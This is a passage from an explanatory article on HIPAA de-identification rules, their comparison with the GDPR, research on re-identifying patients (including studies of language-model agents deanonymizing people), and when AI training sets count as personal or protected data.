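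The university replied that it had received no money. Pallmeyer held that a sale under HIPAA includes any disclosure in exchange for direct or indirect remuneration, and that the licence to use the models appeared to count as remuneration. A hospital that discloses data for research may accept only a reasonable fee to cover the cost of preparing and sending the data.

Dinerstein had therefore plausibly alleged a breach of contract, but he could not show that it had caused him a financial loss. Pallmeyer rejected his argument that he had overpaid for his care. She also found no basis for a royalty because he had not shown a property right in his medical information. The privacy claim failed because Illinois courts had not recognised the kind of claim for breach of medical confidentiality that he proposed.

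The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal on 11 July 2023 for a different reason. Federal courts hear claims only from people who have suffered a concrete injury or are about to, and Dinerstein's fear that Google might identify him was speculative. The agreement prohibited Google from trying to identify patients (Justia's *Dinerstein v. Google, LLC* (2023)). The judges wrote that he was challenging "the lawfulness of an event that caused him no harm" (quoted in Morgan Lewis' *Privacy Class Action Against Google, University of Chicago Medical Center Rejected* (2023)).

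Morgan Lewis, a law firm, concludes that a data holder is not liable without "some bad intent or actual bad act". That goes further than the ruling, which decided whether Dinerstein could sue in federal court, not whether the university had complied with HIPAA. HHS can enforce the Privacy Rule even when no patient has been injured. Pallmeyer's reading of "sale" doesn't bind other courts, but the appeal did not reject it. A hospital that gives a company a limited data set and receives free use of the resulting model therefore still risks having sold PHI without authorisation. The hospital can avoid this risk by de-identifying the records first, because the prohibition on selling PHI does not apply to de-identified data.

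## The HIPAA safe harbour and expert determination

Under section 164.514(a) of the Privacy Rule, reproduced in eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*, health information is de-identified if it is not individually identifiable in the sense used in the definition of PHI.

Section 164.514(b) gives a covered entity only two ways to determine that health information is not individually identifiable. Under the *safe harbour*, the entity removes eighteen kinds of identifier and must not know that the remaining information could identify someone. Under *expert determination*, a qualified person finds that the risk of identification is very small and documents why.

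Krzyzanowski and Manson (2022), in *Twenty Years of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act Safe Harbor*, say the safe harbour is the de facto standard because its instructions look clear and expert determination puts a lot of pressure on the expert. OCR's 2012 guidance is still the main official explanation of both methods. It lacks the force of law, but OCR enforces the Privacy Rule. HHS published a revision of the rule on 19 November 2026, and the revision takes effect in January 2027. None of the changes that Hellman (2026) lists in *HHS Finalizes HIPAA Privacy Rule Changes* concerns de-identification.

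### The eighteen identifiers

The rule lists the identifiers from (A) to (R) in no helpful order. They are easier to remember in six groups.

| Group | Number | Identifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Name and contact details | 4 | Names; telephone numbers; fax numbers; email addresses |
| Place and time | 2 | Areas smaller than a state; dates more specific than the year, together with ages over 89 |
| Numbers that institutions issue | 5 | Social Security numbers; medical record numbers; health plan beneficiary numbers; account numbers; certificate and licence numbers |
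| Machines and the internet | 4 | Vehicle identifiers and serial numbers, including number plates; device identifiers and serial numbers; web addresses; IP addresses |
| The body | 2 | Biometric identifiers, including finger and voice prints; full-face photographs and comparable images |
| Everything else | 1 | Any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code |

Under the safe harbour, a hospital must remove the listed identifiers of the patient and of the patient's relatives, employers and household members. For example, it must remove the telephone number of the patient's daughter and the name of the factory where the patient works.

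Removing an identifier can mean replacing it with a category name, a random value or a pseudonym, according to the Network for Public Health Law (2020). A file that keeps part of an identifier, such as patients' initials or the last four digits of their Social Security numbers, does not meet the safe harbour standard.

### Where hospitals go wrong

The rule on ZIP codes is a compromise. HHS's 1999 proposal allowed nothing more precise than the state, after a researcher had matched unnamed hospital records to a voter list. Following public comments, HHS let hospitals keep the first three digits of a ZIP code if more than 20,000 people live in the area covered by all codes starting with those digits. For smaller areas, the hospital must change the three digits to 000.

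Some researchers have read this as permission to publish any five-digit ZIP code, or any other area, with 20,000 residents. The rule's wording allows neither. Even the name of a county with 900,000 people must be removed, because counties are on the list. Krzyzanowski and Manson trace some of the confusion to HHS, whose web page for a 2010 workshop referred to "geocodes" instead of ZIP codes.

OCR's guidance lists seventeen prefixes that fell below the threshold in the 2000 census, including Mrs Harlow's, 036. OCR warns hospitals not to rely on the list if newer census figures exist.

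John D. Cook's *The 18 HIPAA Safe Harbor identifiers explained* notes that correctly replacing a sparse ZIP prefix with 000 can still reveal the prefix if the record also names the state and that state has only one sparse prefix. Wyoming has several such prefixes on the 2000 list, but New Hampshire has only 036, so "New Hampshire, ZIP 000" means 036. A prefix can also cross a state line, in which case the prefix and the state together may describe a much smaller population than the prefix alone.

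Under the safe harbour method, only the year can stay in dates directly related to the patient, including test dates. "March 2026" has to become "2026", so researchers cannot use safe harbour data to study whether flu admissions rise in winter.

Ages up to 89 can stay, but all higher ages have to go into a single category, "90 or older". This also applies to dates that imply such an age. If a record of treatment in 2010 gives the patient's year of birth as 1910, it shows that the patient was about 100, so the hospital has to write "on or before 1920" instead.

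The word "pacemaker" can stay in a record, but the pacemaker's serial number can't, because the hospital or manufacturer may have a list of who received which one. The number plate of a car in an accident report can't stay either. A photograph of a rash on someone's elbow doesn't count as a full-face photograph, but a distinctive tattoo beside the rash could count as a unique characteristic. X-ray files often contain the patient's name and record number, even though the images don't show faces.

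The last item on the list, any other unique number, characteristic or code, includes clinical trial record numbers and the barcodes that some systems assign to each patient. It also covers many disguised identifiers. For example, the hospital might replace Mrs Harlow's record number with a *hash*, a string that a program computes from the number and that can't be directly converted back. Her number has seven digits, so anyone with the program can hash all ten million possible numbers in seconds and see which one matches. OCR therefore treats a hash made without a secret key as an identifier.

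Section 164.514(c), however, lets the hospital attach a code, such as a random number, so that it can re-identify the record later, provided that it does not derive the code from information about the patient, use it for anything else or disclose how to decode it. HHS proposed an explicit exception to the catch-all for such codes.

### What may stay

The safe harbour list of identifiers to remove does not include diagnoses, test results, medicines, sex, ethnicity, the state or the year. It also omits the names of the doctors and nurses who treated the patient, since the rule covers only patients and their relatives, employers and household members. Most of the clinical content of a record, apart from its timing, therefore remains available for training a model.

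### What the hospital knows

Removing the identifiers is not enough if the hospital has *actual knowledge* that the remaining information could identify a patient, alone or in combination with other information. OCR interprets this as "clear and direct knowledge" and gives four examples of hospitals that would fail:

- The hospital knows that a record gives the patient's occupation as former president of the state university.
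- It knows that the researcher who will receive the data has a relative in it, and that the details of the relative's operations would be enough to recognise them.
- It knows that the press reported an unusual event in the record, such as the birth of a very large number of babies at once.
- Someone has told it that the recipient has a table or an algorithm for identifying the patients.

Knowing about published studies on re-identification does not by itself count as the "actual knowledge" that rules out the safe harbour. OCR does not expect a hospital to assume that every recipient has the researchers' skills, because the safe harbour is supposed to be simple.

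The hospital must remove a listed identifier wherever it appears, including in free text, if it is recognisable as one. This can be hard to judge, since "5/97" could be a date or a ratio. In one of OCR's examples, a doctor's notes mention that the patient is executive vice president of the state university, and the hospital has to delete the remark. In another, the notes for a new patient contain only the words "Newark, NJ". OCR lets these stay because they could refer to the patient's home, a previous doctor or a car accident.

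A weakness of the condition is that a hospital is less likely to have actual knowledge if it never looks for newspaper reports about its patients. OCR limits this a little by asking in its examples whether the hospital "must have concluded" that the patient was identifiable. A hospital therefore can't ignore what is plain from the record, but it has no duty to search for other information.

### The discharge note, line by line

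| In the US hospital's note | Why the rule applies | After the safe harbour |
|---|---|---|
| Edith Harlow | Name | Removed |
| Aged 91 | Age over 89 | 90 or older |
| 12 Mill Lane | Area smaller than a state | Removed |
| ZIP 036xx | 20,000 people or fewer, on the 2000 figures | 000 |
| Record number 4471902 | Medical record number | Removed, or replaced by a random code |
| Admitted 14 March 2026 | Date more specific than the year | 2026 |
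| Erdheim–Chester disease | Not on the list | Kept |
| Wife of the town's former mayor | Possibly the catch-all | Uncertain |

If the hospital applies only the seventeen specific items, this is the result:

> Aged 90 or older, ZIP 000. Admitted 2026. Diagnosis: Erdheim–Chester disease. Wife of the town's former mayor.

The remark about the mayor defeats the safe harbour, so the hospital has to delete it. The remark is very close to OCR's example of the former university president, and it makes no difference that the mayor is the patient's husband, because the list of identifiers also covers relatives. The recipient, like the institute that received the coded note, will nearly always know which hospital sent it. That could narrow the search, even though a state has hundreds of former mayors but few university presidents and the note no longer names the town.

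The diagnosis is harder to decide. Its status under the GDPR depended on what the recipient could find out, but here it depends on what the hospital knows. If the hospital knows of a newspaper article about Mrs Harlow's illness, the case resembles OCR's example of a multiple birth, and the hospital has to remove the diagnosis or make it less specific. It has to do the same if it knows that her nephew works in the laboratory that will receive the file. Otherwise the diagnosis can probably stay.

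*Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026) takes a stricter view. It argues that a named specialist facility, a rare diagnosis and a date of treatment can together identify a child with cancer, and that details naming the institution fall under the safe harbour's catch-all category. In Mrs Harlow's case the exact date has already been removed, so the hospital's name is the detail to check.

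With the remark deleted and the useless ZIP code dropped, the record reads:

> Woman aged 90 or older. Admitted 2026. Diagnosis: Erdheim–Chester disease.

### Expert determination

An expert can approve data that still contains some of the eighteen identifiers, such as exact dates. The expert must determine that the risk is "very small" that an anticipated recipient could identify a patient from the data, alone or combined with other reasonably available information.

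The rule does not require the expert to have a particular degree or certificate. In an investigation, OCR would look at the expert's training, professional experience and actual practice in de-identifying health data. The expert has to document the methods and results that justify the conclusion, and the hospital has to show OCR that documentation on request.

OCR deliberately gives no number for "very small", because the risk depends on who receives the data and what else they have. It describes three properties that experts look at:

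1. *Replicability* is whether a value stays the same for a person over time. A birth date does, but a blood glucose reading does not.
2. *Availability* is whether the value also appears with a name in a source the recipient could get. Birth and marriage registries are often public, while laboratory reports are not. Cost matters too. When OCR wrote its guidance, voter lists were free in North Carolina and cost over $15,000 in Wisconsin, so the same data could be riskier to release in one state than in the other.
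3. *Distinguishability* is how far the values single a person out. Year of birth, sex and a three-digit ZIP code are a unique combination for about 0.04% of US residents. Full date of birth, sex and a five-digit ZIP code are unique for more than half.

An attacker needs all three. For example, a patient's potassium reading to two decimal places may be unique, but few outsiders have a list of named people and their readings.

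Attributes such as age, sex and postcode, which don't name a person but can single one out in combination, are known as *quasi-identifiers*. Suppose $k$ people in a file share the same quasi-identifiers. Someone who knows these facts about a patient, and knows that the patient is in the file, has a chance of

$$\frac{1}{k}$$

of picking the right record. A file in which every record matches at least $k$ people in this way is *k-anonymous*.

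An outsider who does not know whether the patient is in the file is less likely to identify the patient correctly, because people outside the file may also match. In OCR's example, a file contains one 25-year-old man from a region where five such men live, so the chance of naming him correctly is one in five. An expert who has no population figures should assume that he is the only one in the region, and the expert in OCR's example recommends removing his record.

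OCR sets no minimum for $k$, but some public bodies use numeric thresholds. The US agency that runs Medicare withholds any figure that comes from fewer than 11 patients, and *PrivMeSA* (2026), a paper on medical AI systems, adopts the same cut-off in its tests. The privacy commissioner of Ontario has used a risk threshold of 0.09, according to *Conformal Privacy Auditing* (2026), which is almost the same because 1/11 is about 0.09. Whether a one-in-eleven chance is "very small" is debatable, and it is probably too high for a file anyone can download.

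If the risk is too high, the expert can suppress values, make them less precise, or replace them with slightly different ones, for example by moving each age up or down by up to two years. The expert may also consider a recipient's agreement not to identify anyone, though this does not replace the required analysis. If the hospital releases two versions of a file, say one with exact ages and vague locations and another with the reverse, the expert has to check that nobody could combine them.

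Some experts certify data as de-identified only for a limited period, because technology and public records change. When the period ends, OCR expects a new assessment of future releases, but data already released does not automatically lose its de-identified status.

The expert determination test considers how likely identification is, not how much harm it would do. *Practical and Ready-to-Use Methodology to Assess the re-identification Risk in Anonymized Datasets* (2025) argues for counting both, because revealing someone's HIV diagnosis is worse than revealing that they had a cold. An expert can set a stricter limit for an HIV clinic's records, but the rule does not require it.

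### Comparison with the GDPR

| | Safe harbour | Expert determination | Anonymous data under the GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Eighteen identifiers removed, no actual knowledge | Very small risk of identification | Nobody identifiable by means reasonably likely to be used |
| Whose position counts | The hospital's own knowledge | Anticipated recipients | Anyone for whom the data should be anonymous, and likely later recipients |
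| Hospital keeps a list of codes | Allowed | Allowed | Data stays personal for the hospital |
| Identification becomes easier later | The list of identifiers stays the same | The expert may have set an end date | Data can become personal |

Expert determination is much closer to the GDPR than the safe harbour is. Expert determination and the GDPR both depend on what particular recipients could realistically do, and neither sets a numerical threshold. But promises not to identify anyone carry less weight in the European Data Protection Board's draft guidelines than in an expert's assessment. The two also differ over inference. If all eleven women who share Mrs Harlow's age band and postcode have the same disease, a neighbour can't tell which record is hers but still learns her diagnosis. An expert could reasonably find that nobody has identified her record, but the file would fail the No Inference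 criterion in the Board's draft.

Data can pass the safe harbour and still be personal data in the EU. Suppose the US hospital sends a German company 50,000 records with each patient's sex, age, state, year of treatment, complete list of medicines and doctor's name. The hospital has removed everything on the safe harbour list and does not know that the company also runs a reminder app, where many Americans have entered their names, ages and medicines. A woman of 67 who takes an unusual combination of nine medicines may be the only match in both files, so the company could find her name with a simple search. The file is therefore personal data for the company, and also special category data. The doctors' names are personal data about the doctors in any case.

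The reverse is also possible. Suppose the hospital sends a research institute in Portugal 40,000 records that contain only sex, ten-year age band up to "80 or over", quarter of admission and one of ten broad diagnostic groups. These categories form 720 combinations, with about 56 patients each on average. Before sending the file, the hospital deletes every record whose combination has fewer than 20 patients. Someone who knows a patient's sex, age and quarter of admission would typically find more than 500 matching records with a mixture of diagnoses. If the institute has no other information about the patients, it could reasonably treat the file as anonymous under the GDPR.

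The same file fails the safe harbour because a quarter is more specific than a year, so it is still PHI for the US hospital. The hospital can replace the quarter with the year, send the file as a limited data set under a data use agreement, or ask an expert, who would have little difficulty approving it as it stands.

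## Whether data stripped of identifiers can be traced back to people

Removing identifiers from records can fail in two ways. The software may miss an identifier, such as a surname in the middle of a sentence, or it may remove every identifier on its list but leave enough information for someone to work out who the patient is. Better software misses fewer surnames, but it does little to protect a patient with a rare illness, because researchers want to study the illness and so it is usually left in the record.

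### How the software finds identifiers

In an early study cited in *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification* (Zambare, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2026), people took about 87 seconds on average to de-identify a clinical note. At that rate, 200,000 notes would take nearly 5,000 hours, so hospitals use software.

The oldest programs for removing identifiers follow rules, such as searching for the shape of a telephone number or checking words against lists of names and places. These programs are fast and predictable, but they struggle to distinguish the month May from a patient named May. Trained taggers, often versions of a small language model called BERT, learn from notes in which people have marked the identifiers. They use the surrounding words to label each token as identifying or not. Large language models don't need this training. A hospital can write a prompt that describes the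 identifiers, and the model lists them or returns the note without them.

Researchers measure these tools mainly by *recall*, the share of identifiers in the text that the tool removes, and *precision*, the share of removed items that are identifiers. Mrs Harlow's US note contains six items from the safe-harbour list. Suppose a program removes five of them, misses the ZIP code, and also deletes "Erdheim–Chester" because it looks like a pair of surnames. Its recall and precision are both 5/6, or 83%.

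*A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (Burkin, 2026) compared ways of finding identifiers in intensive-care nursing notes whose real identifiers had been replaced with invented ones. During development, pattern rules alone found 26% of the identifiers, a clinical tagger 87%, and a language model running on a single workstation 96%. The tagger and the language model together found 99%. In the final test, a combination of all three missed 10 of 889 identifiers, but nearly half of what it removed was not identifying. Asking the language model to check its own findings made the results worse, because it discarded about a quarter of the true identifiers.

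### Identifiers that the human reviewers missed

Recall figures depend on how accurately people labeled the identifiers. In *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI*, Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026) tested ten systems and two simpler baselines on 100 notes from the cancer service of a children's hospital in Houston. Three trained annotators had marked 5,322 identifiers in the notes. TiDE, a tool built at Stanford, found 75.9% of them, though it ran without the list of known patient details it normally uses. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the language model with the best balance of recall and precision, found 96.0%.

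The language models also removed 414 items that the annotators had not marked, which at first counted as errors. An expert reviewed 49 of these and judged every one to be a real identifier, including abbreviations of the hospital's name, codes for operating rooms and names of buildings. The team then relabelled the ten notes with the most disagreement, and Sonnet 4.6's recall on those notes fell from 97% to 85%.

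The team chose those ten notes because of the disagreement, so they are not typical. It is also debatable whether the safe harbour covers every building name, because a building may not indicate where the patient lives. But the finding means that a published recall of 99% may leave out identifiers that neither the software nor the reviewers recognised. Naming the overlooked categories in the prompt was enough to recover 48 of 61 such misses.

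Even a high recall leaves many notes with something in them. The Houston notes contained about 55 identifiers each. If software catches each identifier 99% of the time, and its misses are independent, the chance that it cleans a whole note is

$$0.99^{55} \approx 0.58,$$

so about 42% of notes keep at least one identifier. At 96% recall, nearly nine notes in ten do. Real misses tend to cluster, which lowers these figures, and 72% of the Houston identifiers were dates, which often tell a stranger little. The safe harbour, however, has no allowance for error, so a note that still contains a listed identifier has not met it. An expert can take a measured error rate into account.

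### Notes from another hospital

Software that finds identifiers often does worse on notes unlike those it was trained on. Burkin cites a tagger that found 39% of the names in a set of nursing notes, while dictionary tools found 97%. In *SHIELD*, Posada, Datta and colleagues (2026) labelled 1,381 varied notes from Stanford and trained a small model on about 13,000 others. The model found 79% of hospital names in the Stanford notes but only 39% in an older public collection from elsewhere. The best of four large language models found only 66% of the locations in the Stanford notes.

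Zambare and colleagues trained several models on Canadian referral letters and tested them on American discharge summaries. The recall of a version of BERT barely changed, at 98%, but that of a larger model, Qwen-7B, fell from 90% to 64%, so a larger model isn't necessarily safer.

The same team replaced the American names, addresses and telephone numbers in the test notes with ones typical of other languages. BERT's recall fell from 99% to 80% for Mandarin and 75% for Bengali. A hospital that relied on such a model would protect some patients much less than others because of their names. Training on identifiers from several languages raised recall to 95% or more, even for languages left out of the training.

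### Clinical facts lost

A hospital could raise recall by deleting anything doubtful, but it would also delete medical facts. In *Not What the Doctor Ordered*, Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues (2025) sampled 500 wrong deletions by each tool they tested from each of two sets of notes. A computer scientist and a physician judged whether each deletion had changed something clinically relevant. Depending on the tool, 14 to 89 of the 500 deletions had done so in Canadian referral letters, and 252 to 444 had in American discharge summaries. Physicians rated the effect as serious in most of these cases.

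Deleting diagnoses, test results or drug names makes the notes less useful for training a model. Precision doesn't measure this loss, because deleting a diagnosis lowers it as much as deleting "the". If the program deletes "Erdheim–Chester" from Mrs Harlow's note, the note becomes much safer to share but almost useless for research on her disease.

### The arithmetic of uniqueness

Even if the software works perfectly, whether someone can trace a record depends first on how many people match it. That number can be estimated from ages 0 to 89, about 33,000 five-digit ZIP areas, about 900 three-digit ones, and a population of 340 million Americans.

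| Details in the record | Possible combinations | Average people per combination |
|---|---|---|
| Full birth date, sex, five-digit ZIP | 90 × 365 × 2 × 33,000 ≈ 2.2 billion | 0.16 |
| Birth year, sex, three-digit ZIP | 90 × 2 × 900 = 162,000 | 2,100 |

With full birth dates there are more than six combinations for every American, so most people have one to themselves. If people were spread evenly across the combinations, the chance that nobody else shared a given person's would be $e^{-0.16}$, or about 85%. But ZIP areas differ in population. An area of 60,000 people has an average of 0.9 people per combination, and only about 40% of its residents would be unique.

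A typical person shares the same combination of the coarser details with about 2,000 others. The people who might still stand out are mostly the very old and residents of thinly populated areas, so the safe harbour groups ages over 89 together and blanks out ZIP codes for areas with few residents.

But a medical record contains more than these three details. Each additional fact that is true of half the remaining people halves the group, so eleven such facts reduce 2,100 people to about one. A disease that affects one person in a thousand reduces them to about two by itself. A few years of diagnoses can easily make a patient unique, even after the software has removed everything on the list.

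Even a unique record can be traced to a person only if another source lists the same facts with a name. OCR's guidance calls this property availability.

### Attacks before language models

In the 1990s, computer scientist Latanya Sweeney identified the medical record of the governor of Massachusetts by matching hospital data to a voter list. In 2000 she estimated that the combination of birth date, sex and five-digit ZIP code was unique for 87% of Americans. Philippe Golle repeated the calculation in 2006 with newer census data and got 63%. In a later study, Sweeney matched newspaper reports to hospital data that Washington State had released without names, and found unique records for 35 of 81 people named in the reports.

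Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed in 2008 that a few film ratings could pick out a subscriber in a supposedly anonymous Netflix dataset, and they matched some subscribers to public IMDb profiles. Luc Rocher and colleagues estimated in 2019 that fifteen demographic attributes would correctly re-identify 99.98% of Americans in any dataset. This counters the objection that a match in a sample might be the wrong person, but the estimate assumes that the attacker knows all fifteen attributes.

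These attacks show that ordinary facts can identify people, though each took specialist work. They do not show that safe-harbour data is easy to trace. The Massachusetts and Washington data contained ZIP codes that the safe harbour would have removed, and Netflix did not publish health records.

### Language models applied to clinical notes

Two experiments have tried to trace real patients from notes that software had cleaned. Both gave the attacker a great deal of help.

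In *DIRI*, Morris, Campion and colleagues (2024) trained a model to match de-identified notes on heart-failure patients at a New York medical centre to a table of several thousand patients. The table listed details such as birth date, address and record number. After the strongest de-identification tool had masked over 20% of the text, the model still picked the right patient for about 9% of notes. About half of the correct matches on heavily masked notes came from quasi-identifiers. In one case age, sex and city were enough, though the safe harbour would have required removing the city. Training the model took tens of thousands of other notes, and the researchers deliberately chose notes with a lot of identifying detail. The 9% is therefore best read as a test of the de-identification software rather than an estimate of the risk from an outsider.

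Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Paradox of De-identification*, studied 222,949 notes from 170,283 patients at another New York hospital, stripped of identifiers with Philter, a widely used program. They trained a version of BERT to guess six things about each patient or note: sex, borough, year, month, the income level of the area and the type of insurance. They then looked up everyone in the hospital's database who matched the guesses and picked one person at random.

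The best version chose the right patient 0.34% of the time, 37 times as often as an attacker who always guessed the most common values (0.0091%). Applied to 50,000 patients, it would name about 170 correctly, but the attacker would have no way to tell which ones. Jiang and colleagues assumed that the attacker had the complete patient database, which an outsider would not have. They point out, however, that a real attacker could use social media or web searches to narrow the candidates instead of picking at random.

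More troublingly, cleaning the notes removed little of what they revealed about where patients lived. A model predicting patients' boroughs scored 82.8 with the full notes and 78.4 with the cleaned ones, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Some of what remained may come from identifiers Philter missed, but predictions from diagnosis alone scored 58.6, and de-identification tools are not supposed to remove diagnoses.

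### Language models applied to online posts

Experiments outside medicine use a more realistic attacker, an AI agent with little more than the text and a web search.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Paleka and colleagues tested whether an LLM agent could identify 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. They removed the links and other direct identifiers and gave the agent a summary of each person's posts. The agent correctly named 226 people (67%) and gave 25 wrong names, so 90% of the names it gave were correct. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars. People who link to their own LinkedIn page aren't trying to hide, so the agent would probably identify a smaller share of people who are.

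The team also tested the agent on interview transcripts that Anthropic had released with some details removed. Of 33 scientists who discussed their past research, the agent named 9 correctly and 2 wrongly, as far as the researchers could judge by hand.

Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, repeated the Netflix attack with OpenAI's GPT-5. The agent received 1,000 anonymous rating histories and a few ratings from one person, with some of the stars and dates altered. Given only two ratings, it found the right history 79% of the time, compared with 56% for the original method. It worked from plain instructions instead of the purpose-built algorithm used in the original attack. In a separate test, Claude 4.5 linked records to the right person in 16 of 20 cases while doing ordinary analysis, without being asked to identify anyone. This result is relevant to the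 European Data Protection Board's warning that people can identify others by accident.

*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) is the largest test. It used 822 artificial interviews based on public information about real people who had answered questions on Reddit, so the correct identities were known. The best models identified the person in 47% to 48% of the interviews. Among the high-confidence answers from the six strongest models, 89% to 97% were correct. Masking the names of people, places and organisations helped little. In a sample of interviews that the models could identify before masking, at least one model still identified the person in 85%.

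These people all had a public presence, and the interviews drew on it. When Wen and Li searched for the participants in 1,250 real interviews, they found 43 matches (3.4%), which they had no way to confirm.

### Few attacks on properly de-identified health data

Defenders of de-identification reply that hardly anyone has traced patients in health data that met the legal standard. In 2011, Khaled El Emam and colleagues reviewed fourteen published re-identification attacks. Only one was on health records de-identified to an existing standard, and it correctly identified two patients out of about 15,000, or 0.013%.

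This is a good reply to anyone who applies Sweeney's 87% to safe-harbour tables, which contain neither full birth dates nor five-digit ZIP codes. The New York experiments don't refute it, because their attackers started with the hospital's own records. But there is at least one counterexample. IntuitionLabs, a software consultancy, cites a field study by Sweeney that correctly named 25% of participants in a dataset that met the safe harbour. That was a small environmental health study with unusually rich other information about participants.

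The reply is weaker for free text. The 2011 review covered mostly tables and predates AI agents that search the web. "Properly de-identified" also excludes every note in which the software missed an identifier, and those may be a large share of the notes that hospitals release. The lack of published attacks is limited evidence of safety, since criminals and insurers have no reason to publish, and researchers who hold such data have usually promised not to re-identify anyone.

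No experiment described here gave a web-searching agent real notes that met the safe harbour standard. Such an agent would most likely fail for most patients, because nothing about their illness is online, and succeed for a minority whose notes mention an unusual job, an accident in the news or a prominent relative. Mrs Harlow is in that minority as long as her note includes the remark about the mayor.

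A file's average re-identification risk can therefore be low even when the risk for a few patients is high. An expert who judges the file as a whole might call the risk very small, but the file would fail the Board's person-by-person test for anonymous data.

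## When a training set is personal or protected data

Whether a training set is personal or protected data depends on its contents and on whether its holder could identify the people it describes. Under HIPAA, it also depends on who the holder is. Developers train models on text and images from the web, hospital records, and material derived from these, such as embeddings and synthetic data.

### Scraped web text

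Suppose Mrs Harlow's daughter posts the whole discharge note on a public blog. A crawler, a program that follows links and saves pages, copies the post into a training set. The post names Mrs Harlow, so it is personal data for the developer. The GDPR has no general exception for information that anyone can read online.

Deleting her name from the copy is not enough to anonymise it, because while the blog stays online, anyone who has the copy can paste a sentence from it into a search engine and find the original. The European Data Protection Board's draft guidelines on anonymisation count a simple web search as a means of identification.

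HIPAA does not apply to the developer's copy, even though the text began as a hospital record. If the hospital had published the note by mistake, it would have broken the Privacy Rule, but the rule still would not bind a developer who copied the page. The answer could change if a hospital did the scraping. A hospital that collected posts from patient forums to train its own model would have received identifiable health information, and on a literal reading of the definition, the posts would be PHI.

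Most web pages are not about anyone in particular, but the Board's rule on files that mix personal and anonymous data brings the whole crawl within the GDPR unless the developer handles the parts separately. Even if only one page in a million described an identifiable person, a crawl of ten billion pages would contain 10,000 such pages. The developer would have to find them, store them apart and train on the rest. This is realistic for a collection of chemical formulas with a few authors' names attached, but not for a general crawl, because no filter finds every page about a person.

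HIPAA has no equivalent rule. Its definitions concern information about an individual, so a surname the software missed in one patient's note would not turn other patients' notes into PHI.

### Tokens and shuffled text

Splitting text into tokens or shuffling it before training does not anonymise it. The developer has the list of tokens, so it can turn the tokens back into text, just as someone with the key can decrypt an encrypted file. The Board takes a similar view of encryption, which limits who can read data but is reversible by design.

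Shuffling changes the order in which the model is trained on the passages, but not their text. If the software cuts the note into short pieces before shuffling, one piece might read "Edith Harlow, aged 91, of 12 Mill Lane", which still names her, and another might read "Diagnosis: Erdheim–Chester disease".

Shuffling each column of a hospital's patient table independently breaks the link between names and diagnoses, because the rows no longer describe real patients. But if the table includes a column of names, it still shows that each person named was a patient at the hospital, which is health data.

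### Scraped images and the CommonPool audit

*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) examines DataComp CommonPool, a public set of 12.8 billion captioned images. Its makers took the image addresses from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of the web, and released the set in 2023 for academic research, but the licence does not forbid commercial use.

The team downloaded a random 0.1% of the set, or 12.8 million entries, in April 2025. They used software to read any text inside the images, then ran Presidio, Microsoft's tool for detecting personal information, on that text and on the captions. Presidio produced many false positives, such as random digits flagged as account numbers, so the team inspected flagged entries by eye and counted only those they could confirm. The tools also missed some personal information, particularly in languages other than English,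 so the confirmed counts are minimums.

For résumés, the team started with a keyword search and narrowed down the results:

| Stage | Images |
|---|---|
| Matched words such as "resume" or "curriculum vitae" | 3,770 |
| Still available to download | 3,634 |
| Legible and not obviously fake | 805 |
| Matched to a real person's online presence on at least three details | 168 |

The sample was a thousandth of the set, so its 168 matches suggest about 168,000 in the whole set. Allowing for sampling error, the team estimated between 136,000 and 200,000. Some of the 168 résumés gave a home address, a disability, a criminal record or the birth dates of the applicant's children.

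The team also found 142 entries that linked a full name to a sexual orientation, religion, race or ethnicity. Other images showed passports, driving licences, and credit cards with their security codes. One showed a child unconscious in a hospital bed, with a caption that gave the child's full name and condition.

CommonPool's makers ran a face detector to protect people, and the download script blurs the detected faces unless the user turns this off. Hong and colleagues estimated that the detector missed at least 100 million images of real faces. Blurring also does little to protect someone whose name is in the caption, or whose name and exact location are in the metadata that cameras and editing programs attach to a photograph.

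A recognisable photograph of a person is personal data, and most holders can identify the person, for example from the caption or with a reverse image search. For a picture to fall outside the GDPR, a developer would have to blur the face and remove the caption, the metadata and anything distinctive in the background, and the original would also have to be hard to find.

CommonPool's makers distribute a table of image addresses and captions, not the images themselves. When someone found their own leaked medical records through LAION-5B, an earlier dataset of the same type, one of its makers replied that the website was responsible because the dataset's curators "are not hosting any of these images". This is a weak defence under the GDPR. Collecting and publishing captions that name people is itself processing, and an address that leads anyone to a person's medical records makes that person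 identifiable. HIPAA would not restrict the curators or the people who download the set, since neither are covered entities.

American state privacy laws might apply to companies that use such sets, but many exempt public information. Hong and colleagues explain that California's law excludes information that a business reasonably believes the person lawfully made public. They want lawmakers to narrow these exceptions, because people who post a résumé to find a job have not agreed to its use in training.

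### Hospital records on their way to a developer

Suppose the US hospital wants an outside company to train a model on 200,000 discharge notes. If the hospital de-identifies the notes first, they pass through four stages.

1. The hospital copies the notes from its record system into a separate store. The copy is PHI.
2. It hires a contractor to prepare the notes. The contractor is a business associate, so its copy is PHI too.
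3. With the hospital's permission, the contractor de-identifies a copy by one of HIPAA's two methods. HIPAA stops applying to that copy here, while the originals remain PHI.
4. The developer receives the de-identified copy. It may train on the notes, combine them with other data or sell them, within the limits of its contract and other laws.

If the contractor's software missed Mrs Harlow's surname, her note never stopped being PHI, and the hospital has probably disclosed it unlawfully.

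The hospital can also send identifiable notes, for example with patients' authorisation or under a research waiver. HIPAA governs this disclosure, but not what a developer working on its own behalf then does with the notes, because that developer is neither a covered entity nor a business associate. The authorisation form must include a warning that the recipient might pass the information on and that the Privacy Rule might no longer protect it.

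A developer that receives a limited data set is bound by contract through the data use agreement. If the hospital learns of a pattern of serious breaches of the agreement, it must try to stop them. If it fails, it must stop sending data and report the developer to HHS. The developer may therefore have stricter obligations with a limited data set than with full notes that patients have authorized the hospital to share.

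HIPAA can apply to the developer later. If the developer runs the finished model for the hospital and receives new notes to do so, it becomes a business associate for that work. That does not make its old training copy PHI again.

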